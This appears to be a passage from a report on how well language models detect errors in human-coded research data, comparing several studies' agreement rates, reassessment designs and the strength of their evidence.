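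A model can also review human work directly. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a model that checked data people had already extracted. It proposed 53 changes, and the researchers thought 12 of them (23 percent) might add something useful. Four of the others were passages that didn't come from the study it was checking. The model found no major errors, but this is weak evidence that the human data were accurate, since a poor reviewer would also find few real problems.

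Other researchers have looked for human errors without reassessing any items. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026), two language models recorded whether each article built on an existing disease model. The models agreed with each other on 87.1 percent of articles, but with the human data on only 77.6 and 80.0 percent. The paper suggests that such a pattern may point to errors in the human data.

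If all three raters made their mistakes independently, the three-rater formula given earlier would support this reading, with the human data about 83 percent accurate and the models about 91 and 95 percent. But two models that tended to make the same mistakes could produce the same agreement rates. The paper therefore calls the method a proposed diagnostic and not a demonstrated correction. Having someone judge the disputed articles without seeing any of the answers would be a better test.

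### How strong is the evidence?

The four main studies have several weaknesses in common.

| Study | Did anyone recheck agreed items? | Was the reassessor blind? | What happened when the reassessor upheld the human rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories | No | Only to which label was whose | It counted as a model error |
| Smoking messages | No | To the model's answer, but not the human's | It counted as a model error |
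| Risk of bias | No | No | It counted in the humans' favour |
| Distress | 30 interviews, but only to measure reliability | Only to which model it was | It counted as a model error |

None of the studies used a sample of items the raters agreed on to correct its results, so they don't establish how accurate the people or the models were overall. Adam and colleagues also left out 272 milder disagreements, such as "low" versus "probably low".

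All four studies treated an upheld human rating as evidence against the model. That is reasonable if the reassessor would usually notice a human mistake, but none of the researchers tested this on items with known answers. A reassessor who knows that every label is disputed may also reject too many of them, and the smoking expert reviewed only labels that the model had contradicted.

The comparisons between raters are more reliable than the accuracy figures, because mistakes that both raters make don't affect the difference in accuracy between them. In the smoking test data, the human labels were right in 55 percent of disputes and the model in 39 percent. Disputes made up about 15 percent of the messages, so the human labels were about 2.4 percentage points more accurate overall (0.15 × 16). In the validation data, the gap was less than one point. In the training data, the model was right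 in nearly twice as many disputes as the human labels, but it was only 0.2 points more accurate overall because disputes were so rare.

The risk-of-bias study doesn't clearly show whether the people or the model rated better. If we count each in-between verdict toward whichever side of the line it fell on, the expert agreed with the people 47 times and with the model 38 times. Two equally good raters would produce a split at least this uneven nearly 40 percent of the time. The difference is less than one percentage point across all 1,007 ratings, and the expert was not blind.

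The memory result is harder to dismiss. A second reassessor judged many of the same disputes and sided with the model 66 percent of the time, close to the first reassessor's 64 percent. If the model and the original scorers were equally good, the first reassessor would have had to wrongly reject the human label in about a third of the disputes where it was right, and never wrongly reject the model's.

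That could still happen if the reassessors applied different rules from the original scorers. Another research group had scored 10,000 of the 17,632 memories, and Mistica and colleagues acknowledge that groups differ in how they treat ambiguous answers. The 64 percent figure also doesn't apply to all disputes, because the researchers sampled up to 250 from each category, which gave rarer categories more weight.

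The best-supported conclusion is that trained people make mistakes that even a modest model can help to find. Where the human and model labels differed, an expert who had not seen the model's answers rejected 53 percent of the human labels in the smoking validation data and 45 percent in the test data. The model was also wrong in more than half of these cases, so the evidence doesn't support adopting its answer whenever it differs from a person's.

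Newer models have overtaken all those in these studies. BERT dates from 2018, Llama-3 8B was small even when Meta released it, and GPT-5-mini is the small version of a 2025 model. Kim and colleagues graded the written reasons with newer models than the ones they were testing. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* page, otto-SR used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, while Gartlehner and colleagues used versions of Claude from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet.

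The models' error rates in these studies are therefore out of date. More accurate models should be right in a larger share of their disputes with the same people, as in the 1,000-item example. The study of JEV and GPT-6 Astra described earlier is consistent with this. When both AI judges contradicted a label on one test set, the reassessment nearly always agreed with the judges. But a stronger model won't necessarily be better at finding mistakes in its own training labels, because it may also be better at memorising those labels.
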